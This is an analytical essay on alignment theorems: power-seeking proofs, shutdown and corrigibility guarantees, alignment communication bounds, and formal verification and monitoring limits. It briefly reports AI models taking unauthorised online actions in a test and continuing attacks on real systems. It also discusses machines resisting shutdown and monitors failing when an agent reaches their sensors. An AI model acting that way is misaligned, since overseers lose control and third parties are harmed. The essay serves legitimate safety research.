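An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The testers knew the model could reach real systems, so the missing safeguard was a limit on what it would do with that access.

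## Theorems that predict danger

Some alignment theorems predict failure. For example, Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy avoids large regret when any reward may be corrupt. Such proofs also depend on modelling assumptions, and a wrong assumption can exaggerate a danger or identify the wrong one, so these results don't deserve more trust just because a false alarm seems less harmful than a false assurance.

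### Counting goals that favour shutdown

The worry behind the off-switch game is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. This is part of a broader idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, which is that capable agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources. Sceptics think the worry comes from reading human instincts into machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

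Suppose the cleaning robot must choose permanently between staying in the kitchen, staying in the bathroom, and entering a cupboard where its owner switches it off. Being off is a state with a reward like any other. Over a long enough future, only the reward of the final state matters. If we know nothing about the robot's goal, we might draw the three rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for only a third of reward functions. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown is best for one in 100.

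The theorem doesn't require reward functions to be drawn at random. If a reward function makes shutdown best, such as 3 for off, 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom, swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, because swapping again restores the originals. So at least as many reorderings of the rewards favour the kitchen as favour shutdown, and others favour the bathroom, which also means staying on. Of the six ways to assign 3, 2 and 1, two favour shutdown and four favour staying on.

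The general version of the theorem compares two separate sets of long-run outcomes, the larger of which contains a relabelled copy of the smaller. "Most reward functions" means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its reorderings favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the reward it could earn per step from then on, averaged over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can settle in either of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

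The complaint about human instincts doesn't apply to the proof, because the robot has no fear of death and shutdown is still worse for most goals. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Changing the assumptions

The count gives every reordering equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier than others. Suppose the designers lean slightly towards shutdown by drawing two numbers for the off state and keeping the higher one. Two of the four draws now belong to the off state, so shutdown is best half the time. With ten draws for the off state, it is best five times in six. Designers who train a machine to accept shutdown are trying to tilt the odds like this, and the theorem does not predict how well they will succeed.

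The theorem also assumes that the robot chooses optimally. Suppose the robot can enter a cupboard or a hall that leads to 100 rooms. A robot that plans far ahead prefers the cupboard for about one reward function in 101. A robot that looks only one move ahead compares just the cupboard and the hall, so it prefers the cupboard for half of the reward functions.

Later theorems relax the assumption that the agent is optimal. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to a wider class of decision rules. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar assumed instead that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this kind of result as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training. If nobody switched the robot off during training, its rewards don't constrain the value of being off, and the counting argument applies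 again. If training included many rewarded shutdowns, the rewards rule out many of the goals that would lead the robot to resist shutdown.

Finally, the share of reward functions for which shutdown is best depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes, even when the robot is the same. If the kitchen and the bathroom are a single outcome called "still running", shutdown is best for half of all reward functions. If the modeller distinguishes 98 places to stand, it is best for one in 99.

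### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) turns this last point into a dilemma. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With eight dreams and two rooms, some dream is best for 80% of reward functions. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would value all the dreams about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will choose.

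Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which seems right. A defender can still reply that the differences between ways of being switched on matter for most goals people might give a machine, while the ways of being off hardly differ for any of them. That is plausible, but it is a claim about actual goals and doesn't follow from symmetry.

His deeper objection is that an agent acts on its own rewards, so what it would do with reordered rewards is irrelevant. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values, 18 make a crime the best choice. He is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing could not easily have given him any of those 18 sets of values. Counting reorderings predicts what machines will do only if training is about as likely to produce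 one reordering as another, and the model doesn't include training.

As evidence that training is more selective than that, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This refusal is weak evidence about how an agent behaves during a task. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems it was attacking were real and carried on. But that is far from trying to take power over humanity, so neither case settles how training affects the goals that matter here.

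Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger conclusion than the theorems provide, namely that many agents will pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal, but an agent might do so for a benign purpose such as saving the whales. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he has other values. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people may close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

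An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), comes closer to the stronger conclusion. Their model divides the universe into regions full of bits. The agent can use up a bit in one region to improve a bit in another, and it gives each region a weight. If the region where humans live has weight 1 and another has weight 2, the agent uses up the human region to improve the other. Thorstad points out that the modeller chooses the weights. If the two weights are swapped, the same mathematics implies that the agent moves resources to the human region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares may be right to argue that even a region with a high weight would end up in an extreme state that humans probably wouldn't like, but the theorem doesn't show this.

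### A partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow and Thorstad by proving a more general result. The agent maximises expected utility over a finite list of outcomes. Its utility function is random in the weak sense that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, no range of utility functions is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent's power is the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

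If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first situation, and will accept some loss or risk to reach it. Staying on usually fits this pattern, because a running machine can normally get the same result as being off by doing nothing.

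Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes gets what it wants with certainty in the first situation and with probability 5/6 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which situation gives the agent more useful power depends on how many of the outcomes it likes.

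The prediction is stronger for an agent that could gain almost complete control over outcomes. If its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and it currently expects 0.5, it would accept almost a 50% risk of the worst outcome to gain such control. If it already expects 0.95, it would accept a risk of less than 5%. Tarsney thinks the result may reveal little about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky.

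Tarsney does not argue that real systems have anything like random goals, so Thorstad's objection about training still applies. The proof also doesn't show that one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. The result supports only a modest warning that, without evidence about a machine's goals, designers have no reason to assume it will accept shutdown. Evidence about its training can raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

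### The cost of reaching agreement

Another kind of pessimistic theorem concerns how much communication alignment needs. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers a group of N people and machines with M tasks. Each task has a function that scores every possible state of the world, and each party has its own beliefs and private information. The parties agree when, for every task, any two of them expect scores that differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

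Nayebi proves that there are functions and beliefs for which every method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. This holds even if all the parties are perfectly rational, cooperative and unlimited in computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

The proof appears in full in Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Each party holds a secret random number from a range of 2^n whole numbers, and the score is the sum of the numbers divided by 2^(n+1). If one party has sent t bits about its number, the other can distinguish at most 2^t cases, and the chance that their estimates are within ε is at most 2ε × 2^t. Agreement therefore requires

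$$t \ge \log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, that is about 5.5 bits per task for each pair.

For one person, one machine and a million unrelated tasks, the bound is small, about 0.7 megabytes. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of tasks, M, is astronomically large, for example if every state of a complicated world needs its own objective.

The factor N² is also doubtful. Nayebi multiplies the bits per pair by the number of pairs, which assumes that no bit helps more than one pair. But in this example, each party could send a rounded number to one party, which adds up the numbers and sends everyone the total. For 100 parties, this takes about 2,800 bits, compared with about 27,000 by the pairwise count, and the gap widens as N grows. The example therefore doesn't establish that the number of bits must grow with the square of N, though another function might.

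Nayebi also shows that two parties who learn about each other's beliefs only by sampling need on the order of a million samples if those beliefs differ only over an event with a probability of about one in a million. He infers that reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) is inevitable in large worlds. He calculates that two parties with limited computing power, imitating perfect reasoners, could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This last figure is an upper limit on the steps one method needs, so it doesn't rule out a much faster method.

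### From the ideal case to the real one

Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal parties, it can only be harder for parties who have limited reasoning ability, communicate over noisy channels or lie. The argument is sound for a fixed problem because ideal parties could imitate anything real parties do, so their best method is at least as efficient as any method real parties could use.

But the proof shows only that at least one problem is hard, and the real problem may be easier. In the example, the secret numbers are independent, so neither party knows anything about the other's. If the machine already knew the human's number to within 1/32 of the range, the requirement would fall from 5.5 bits to about half a bit. A language model trained on human writing has received a lot of information about people before anybody tries to align it.

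Real tasks are also related. An owner's opinions about a million cleaning jobs may follow from a few dozen preferences, which would make the effective M a few dozen. A single sentence, such as "never mix bleach with ammonia", can also cover an event that the robot would rarely encounter by sampling.

Nayebi accepts much of this. His 2025 paper lists conditions that make agreement easier, including small task spaces and nearly shared starting beliefs. His later paper recommends choosing a small set of values and mentions a set he proposes for machines that accept correction. These recommendations are easier to defend than the claim that the problem can only be harder in practice.

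His model also simplifies the problem by assuming that each person already has a settled score for every state. People who haven't made up their minds would need more than good communication. The lower bound still holds without this assumption, since removing it only adds work.

### When an idealisation errs on the safe side

An idealised assumption is conservative if replacing it with a realistic one can only strengthen the claim. Perfect rationality is a conservative assumption in Nayebi's impossibility result, which puts a minimum on the effort that perfectly rational parties need, because their mistakes can't lower that minimum. The same assumption is risky in the off-switch theorem, which guarantees that a machine will defer to a perfectly rational human, because a real human's mistakes can break that guarantee.

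A guarantee proved for the worst environment also holds in any easier environment the theorem covers, but an impossibility result that relies on a specially constructed environment may not hold in an ordinary one. A persuasive impossibility proof therefore assumes capable parties and an easy problem. Everitt and colleagues did this in part. Their agent could reach every state, and many of those states were good, but it still failed. Nayebi's proof assumes capable parties but a hard problem.

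The power-seeking theorem is harder to classify because it predicts behaviour, which need not change in one direction as abilities shrink. In the file-deletion games, giving the user more information could make the best assistant defer less. A robot that plans badly may walk into the cupboard when shutdown would defeat its goal, or avoid the cupboard when shutdown would serve it. Assuming perfect planning is therefore not a cautious way to forecast whether a real machine will resist shutdown.

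Assuming a perfect planner is a cautious way to test an off switch. If the modeller has listed every move a machine could make, and a perfect planner with a given goal can't gain by getting around the switch, then no weaker machine with that goal can either.

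## How to find a hidden assumption and test how much rests on it

Perfect planning is a cautious assumption in one theorem and a risky one in another, so each theorem needs its own inspection. The following steps require only the definitions and the proof:

1. For each symbol, write down what its value can depend on in the model and what it depends on in the world. In the flat, the reward depends only on the room. A real sensor's reading also depends on water, tape and wiring.
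2. Find the line of the proof that would fail if the model included the missing dependence.
3. Weaken the assumption slightly and redo that line. A door that stuck one time in ten cost the cleaning robot less than 1% of its reward, but a bathroom sensor that read 0.81 cost it three quarters.
4. Ask whether the agent could make the assumption false and would gain by doing so. Chance breaks an assumption now and then, but an optimiser breaks it whenever that pays.
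5. Ask which way the error runs, meaning whether the real system is safer or more dangerous than the theorem implies.

It also helps to check that the assumptions can all be true together, because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation on detecting compilers that secretly insert malicious code, used a program to build, for each proof, an example that satisfies all of its assumptions.

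### A guarantee for machines that accept correction

The guarantee proved in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is a good test for these steps because it avoids the weakest premise of the off-switch theorem. A machine is corrigible if it shuts down when asked, doesn't press or interfere with its off switch, builds only corrigible successors, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi's machine is corrigible no matter how badly the human judges. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that it also doesn't need to be uncertain about the human's preferences.

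The setting is one round of Garber and colleagues' game, in which human and machine each see part of the state. The machine can send a message, and then it acts at once, waits for approval or switches itself off. It adds up five scores, each multiplied by a weight:

| Score | What it measures | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U1, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 10 |
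| U2, switch access | Minus the expected change in whether the off switch works | 7 |
| U3, truthfulness | +1 if everything the machine says is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| U4, caution | Minus the average expected change in a list of other things worth preserving, such as the power supply | 5 |
| U5, task | The value of the job, here between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The example weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the smallest possible caution penalty is 1/2. A machine that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, causes as much disruption as it can and fails at its job. A machine that acts at once scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. So the best policy is to wait, whatever the human is like. Similar comparisons are meant to show that the machine tells the truth and avoids disruption, and it then uses its remaining freedom to do the job well.

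Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything, where the action is worth −2 to her and shutting down is worth −1. A corrigible machine asks her, gets a "yes" and does harm. To prove that people benefit, he also assumes that the human is vigilant, meaning she says "off" whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutting down. This restores much of what the off-switch theorem assumed about its human, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

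### A switch that works by definition

The comparison of −2 with −3 left out U2 because a waiting machine scores 0 there. The proof gives the reason "Waiting never disables the switch". Step 1 is to ask what "the switch works" can depend on.

Under Nayebi's definition, the switch works in a state if waiting and hearing "off" leads to a shutdown state. The shutdown states are all the states that can follow when the machine switches itself off, or when it waits and hears "off". Whatever happens after the human says "off" therefore counts as a shutdown. If a wire is broken and the robot hears "off" but goes on mopping, then by definition mopping is a shutdown state and the switch works. U2 is always 0, and the theorem holds even for a robot that nobody can switch off.

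A designer can repair this by defining shutdown independently, for example as a state in which none of the robot's programs is running. U2 can then be negative even when the robot waits, because the owner might approve moving a cupboard and the move might tear the switch's cable. The lowest score for waiting drops from −2 to −9, which is below −3, so the proof fails. Raising the weight on deference from 10 to 14 restores the conclusion that the robot waits, but not that the switch survives.

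The robot will avoid the cupboard only if its model of the flat includes the cable, because U2 compares the robot's own expectations before and after a move. If the model omits the cable, the error is dangerous because the theorem implies that the switch works when it may not. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) finds a related gap in another corrigibility result, which holds only if the states leave out the agent and the shutdown signals.

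Successors are also corrigible by definition, because the action that creates a new agent copies the five scores into it. Nayebi acknowledges that an attacker could overwrite the scores, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, though checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Priorities in an uncertain world

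U3 compares the machine's messages with the true state, but the machine has access only to its own observations. The proof replaces every false sentence with a true one, so it assumes that the machine can tell true sentences from false ones.

Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the hall floor is dry, and saying so would make its owner 20 percentage points more likely to approve a job worth 1. A false statement lowers U3 from 1 to −1, which at a weight of 6 is a loss of 12. Speaking therefore has an expected loss of 0.12 and an expected gain of 0.2, so the robot says the floor is dry and is wrong one time in 100. With these weights, it would accept up to a one in six chance of saying something false if the full value of the task depended on speaking.

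A larger weight on truth shrinks that chance. With an infinite gap between the weights, the machine would never trade truth for task reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities with such gaps. But useful statements about the world are hardly ever certain. A machine with infinite gaps prefers a message with a 1% chance of being false to one with a 1.01% chance, however much more useful the second is. An empty message is never false, so the machine says nothing. Under strict priorities, a lower goal affects the choice only when the options tie exactly on every higher goal, and under uncertainty they almost never do.

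A defender can reply that the safety scores test a single step, so they need no long forecasts. This works for U1, because the robot knows whether it waited. U2 and U4 depend on the robot's own expectations, which it can calculate, but they protect the flat only to the extent that its model of the flat is right. For U3, the robot could limit itself to statements such as "my camera shows a dry floor". Nayebi's formal language allows these, and the robot can be certain of them, but the owner has to judge whether the camera is reliable.

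### Limits of the proof and limits of the theorem

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, multiplying each later round's score by a further factor γ. He requires every safety margin (the amount by which a safe choice outscores an unsafe one) to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in a round. The margin for caution is smaller than the weight on caution, and the largest score is more than 4.5 times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/10. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than a hundredth of the same reward now, so the theorem covers only machines that hardly plan ahead.

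This limit arises because the proof allows for the possibility that one safer move now ruins every later round. Suppose the machine instead always has a move that is certain to get full marks on all four safety scores. A violation that is certain to happen then loses the machine at least half the weight on caution and gains it at most 2/(1 − γ) in task reward. If γ is 0.9, a weight above 40 on caution is enough, with the higher weights raised to match. The theorem therefore needs a harmless move to be available at all times instead of a short-sighted machine.

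That assumption is doubtful. Mopping uses up water, and if the water in the tank is on the caution list with a penalty of 1/2, each mopping loses 2.5 points and can gain at most 2. The robot then scores best by making whichever true remark is most likely to get its owner to refuse. The single-round proof avoids this by assuming that some truthful message always brings the caution penalty to 0. This error tends to make the robot useless rather than dangerous. Designers can take water off the list, but then they must decide item by item what the robot may use up.

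The theorem also assumes that the scores the machine learns from data have a small error on every possible history, whereas the paper's abstract asks only for a small mean-squared error. A learned total that is correct on 9,999 histories in 10,000 and wrong by 1 on the last has a mean-squared error of 0.0001 but a maximum error of 1. With the example weights, the theorem then bounds the probability of failure by 12.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The error is also dangerous because an optimiser searches for histories whose scores are too high.

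The same theorem also contains a slip that makes its bound on failures weaker than it needs to be. It defines planning error as how far the machine falls short on the true scores, but a real planner can only work from the learned ones. Redoing the proof with the learned scores halves the contribution of the learning error.

The guarantee of benefit over many rounds holds only if every round has the maximum value and the error is zero.

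### What a proof checker checks

A proof checker is a program that checks that each step of a proof in a formal language follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. It would accept a correct formal proof about Nayebi's switch, because the proof follows from the definition.

Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything they must trust without proof. Rushby introduced the term in 1981, according to the survey *QED at Large* (2020). *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) lists what must still be trusted after its compiler proofs: that the proof checker is sound, that the processor follows its official specification, and that an unverified program linking the compiled code to outside libraries works.

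Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, measured how often such trust fails. They examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi assumed that one call to the network returns a client's whole request, and crashed when only part arrived |
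| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program had passed, even one asserting a falsehood |

They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas mature unverified systems have many. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Three systems are a small sample, but CompCert, a verified compiler, shows a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that CompCert has had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and that the bugs found were in the trusted parts, mostly in the last stage, which prints the machine instructions.

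One of Verdi's bugs shows how an assumption can hide in a model of computation. The proof had no variable for memory, but if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed the server trying to help the first one catch up.

Fonseca and colleagues also tested specifications by damaging the programs on purpose, which they call negative testing. Changing seven lines of IronFleet disabled the feature that stops it from carrying out a repeated request twice. The damaged program still passed verification, so the specification did not require that feature. Cutting the robot's wire tests Nayebi's theorem in the same way, and the theorem still holds.

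AI systems now write hard proofs that computers can check. Once a checker accepts a proof, the remaining doubt is mostly about the definitions and whether the premises fit the world. AI systems also make it easier to test the premises. A researcher still has to identify an assumption, but can then weaken it and ask a machine for a new proof or a counterexample.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

An attacker looks for false assumptions, much as an optimiser would. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Cryptographers had proved that this key stays secret and that the encryption method is secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could still decrypt and forge traffic.

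The encryption method combines the key with a counter and is secure only if no counter value repeats under the same key. The attacker interferes with the handshake to make the device reinstall the same key, which resets the counter. Two messages are then scrambled the same way, and the attacker can compare them to remove the scrambling. The attacker never learns the key, so the handshake theorem remains true. The encryption theorem also remains true, because the attack breaks its premise about the counter.

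*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptography blog post, asks how the flaw could slip past a formal proof. Vanhoef's slides on the attack, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), answer that nobody had proved the combination secure. Step 1 would have raised the question, because the counter can depend on how often the device installs the key, and step 4 would have shown that the attacker can influence how often that happens.

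*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. The model lets the attacker exploit a repeated counter value, and the paper proves that certain countermeasures are enough to keep the keys secret. Formal methods handled the problem well once the model included the missing variable. But *Igloo* (2020), on verifying distributed systems, points out that formal proofs cannot remove assumptions about what an attacker can do.

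### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes applying this kind of engineering to AI. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The AI can act only through outputs that pass this check.

Critics of formal verification doubt its world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that formal verification only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could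 go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. Such a model can use sets of probabilities to leave everything else open, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do. In both cases, vaguer models give weaker guarantees.

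The other part of the reply is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a simpler, more cautious system when they diverge. The verifier then needs to prove only that the cautious system could recover from the next few steps. According to a 2026 article from the University of York, autonomous vehicles should similarly keep checking whether their assumptions about visibility, sensors and roads still hold.

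A monitor works if the broken assumption shows up in its readings before the damage is done. It doesn't help if the warning comes too late, as with the machine whose two levers look alike until one of them destroys it, if the agent can reach the monitor's sensors, or if a false world produces the same readings as the true one, as in Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds. Monitoring therefore works best against gradual changes that nobody is trying to hide, such as fog or worn brakes.

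Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but moving it can still help. According to the reply, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and with this approach they are written down where others can examine them. A co-author of the framework, commenting under the same post, says a 1979 paper against program verification set computer science back by decades. That is hard to establish, but Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in their study, which supports the view that verification is worth the effort for the parts it covers.

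### Whether such theorems are worth proving

Neth sees a dilemma in the failures of the off-switch theorem. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, allow interesting guarantees but may not fit real machines, while weak assumptions fit more machines but support only weak guarantees. Assumptions that are "just right" may exist, but Neth doubts anybody can identify them while we know so little about what future AI agents will be like.

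One defence is that a theorem with imperfect assumptions can still put a limit on the risk. A proof that a machine accepts correction in a Newtonian world would be good evidence that it does so in ours, because it is hard to see how quantum effects would make it resist. If a theorem shows that a set of premises implies safety, the probability of harm is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. A designer who is 95% sure that all the premises are true can therefore put the risk at no more than 5%. If there are five premises and the designer is 95% sure of each, the limit is 25%.

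The calculation covers only the listed premises. Before 2017, a cautious engineer might have given 99% to every stated premise of the Wi-Fi proofs and left out the one that failed. A low figure is therefore convincing only after someone, preferably not their author, has searched the definitions for unlisted premises. Fonseca and colleagues recommend the same for tests of specifications.

Defenders also argue that a poor fit between model and world is the fault of the particular theorem, not of theorems in general. They point out that standard models of computation describe real computers well, so realistic premises are possible. Verdi's memory failure is a small counterexample, though engineers could find and study it because a crashed server does little lasting damage. Testing is a much weaker safeguard when the first failure may be irreversible.

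In a post for Conjecture, Adam Shimi asks researchers to keep questioning their assumptions and gives a list to check. One is that the problem is bounded, for example that a machine's ability to find unforeseen routes to its goal has a known limit. Shimi calls assuming a bound only because the proof needs it "not an argument, just a wish". He accepts solving the problem without a bound, finding a bound that really holds, or enforcing one.

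Enforcement weakens Neth's dilemma, because a designer doesn't need a theorem about all possible machines. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the problem by defining it relative to specific circumstances, and a designer can sometimes create the circumstances that a proof requires. An engineer could wire the cleaning robot's off switch to its power supply, out of the robot's reach. The owner's "off" would then stop the robot even if the robot's model of the flat were wrong, and somebody could test the switch every week. The switch wouldn't stop a copy of the robot's program running on another computer, so the engineer would also have to prevent the robot from making copies.
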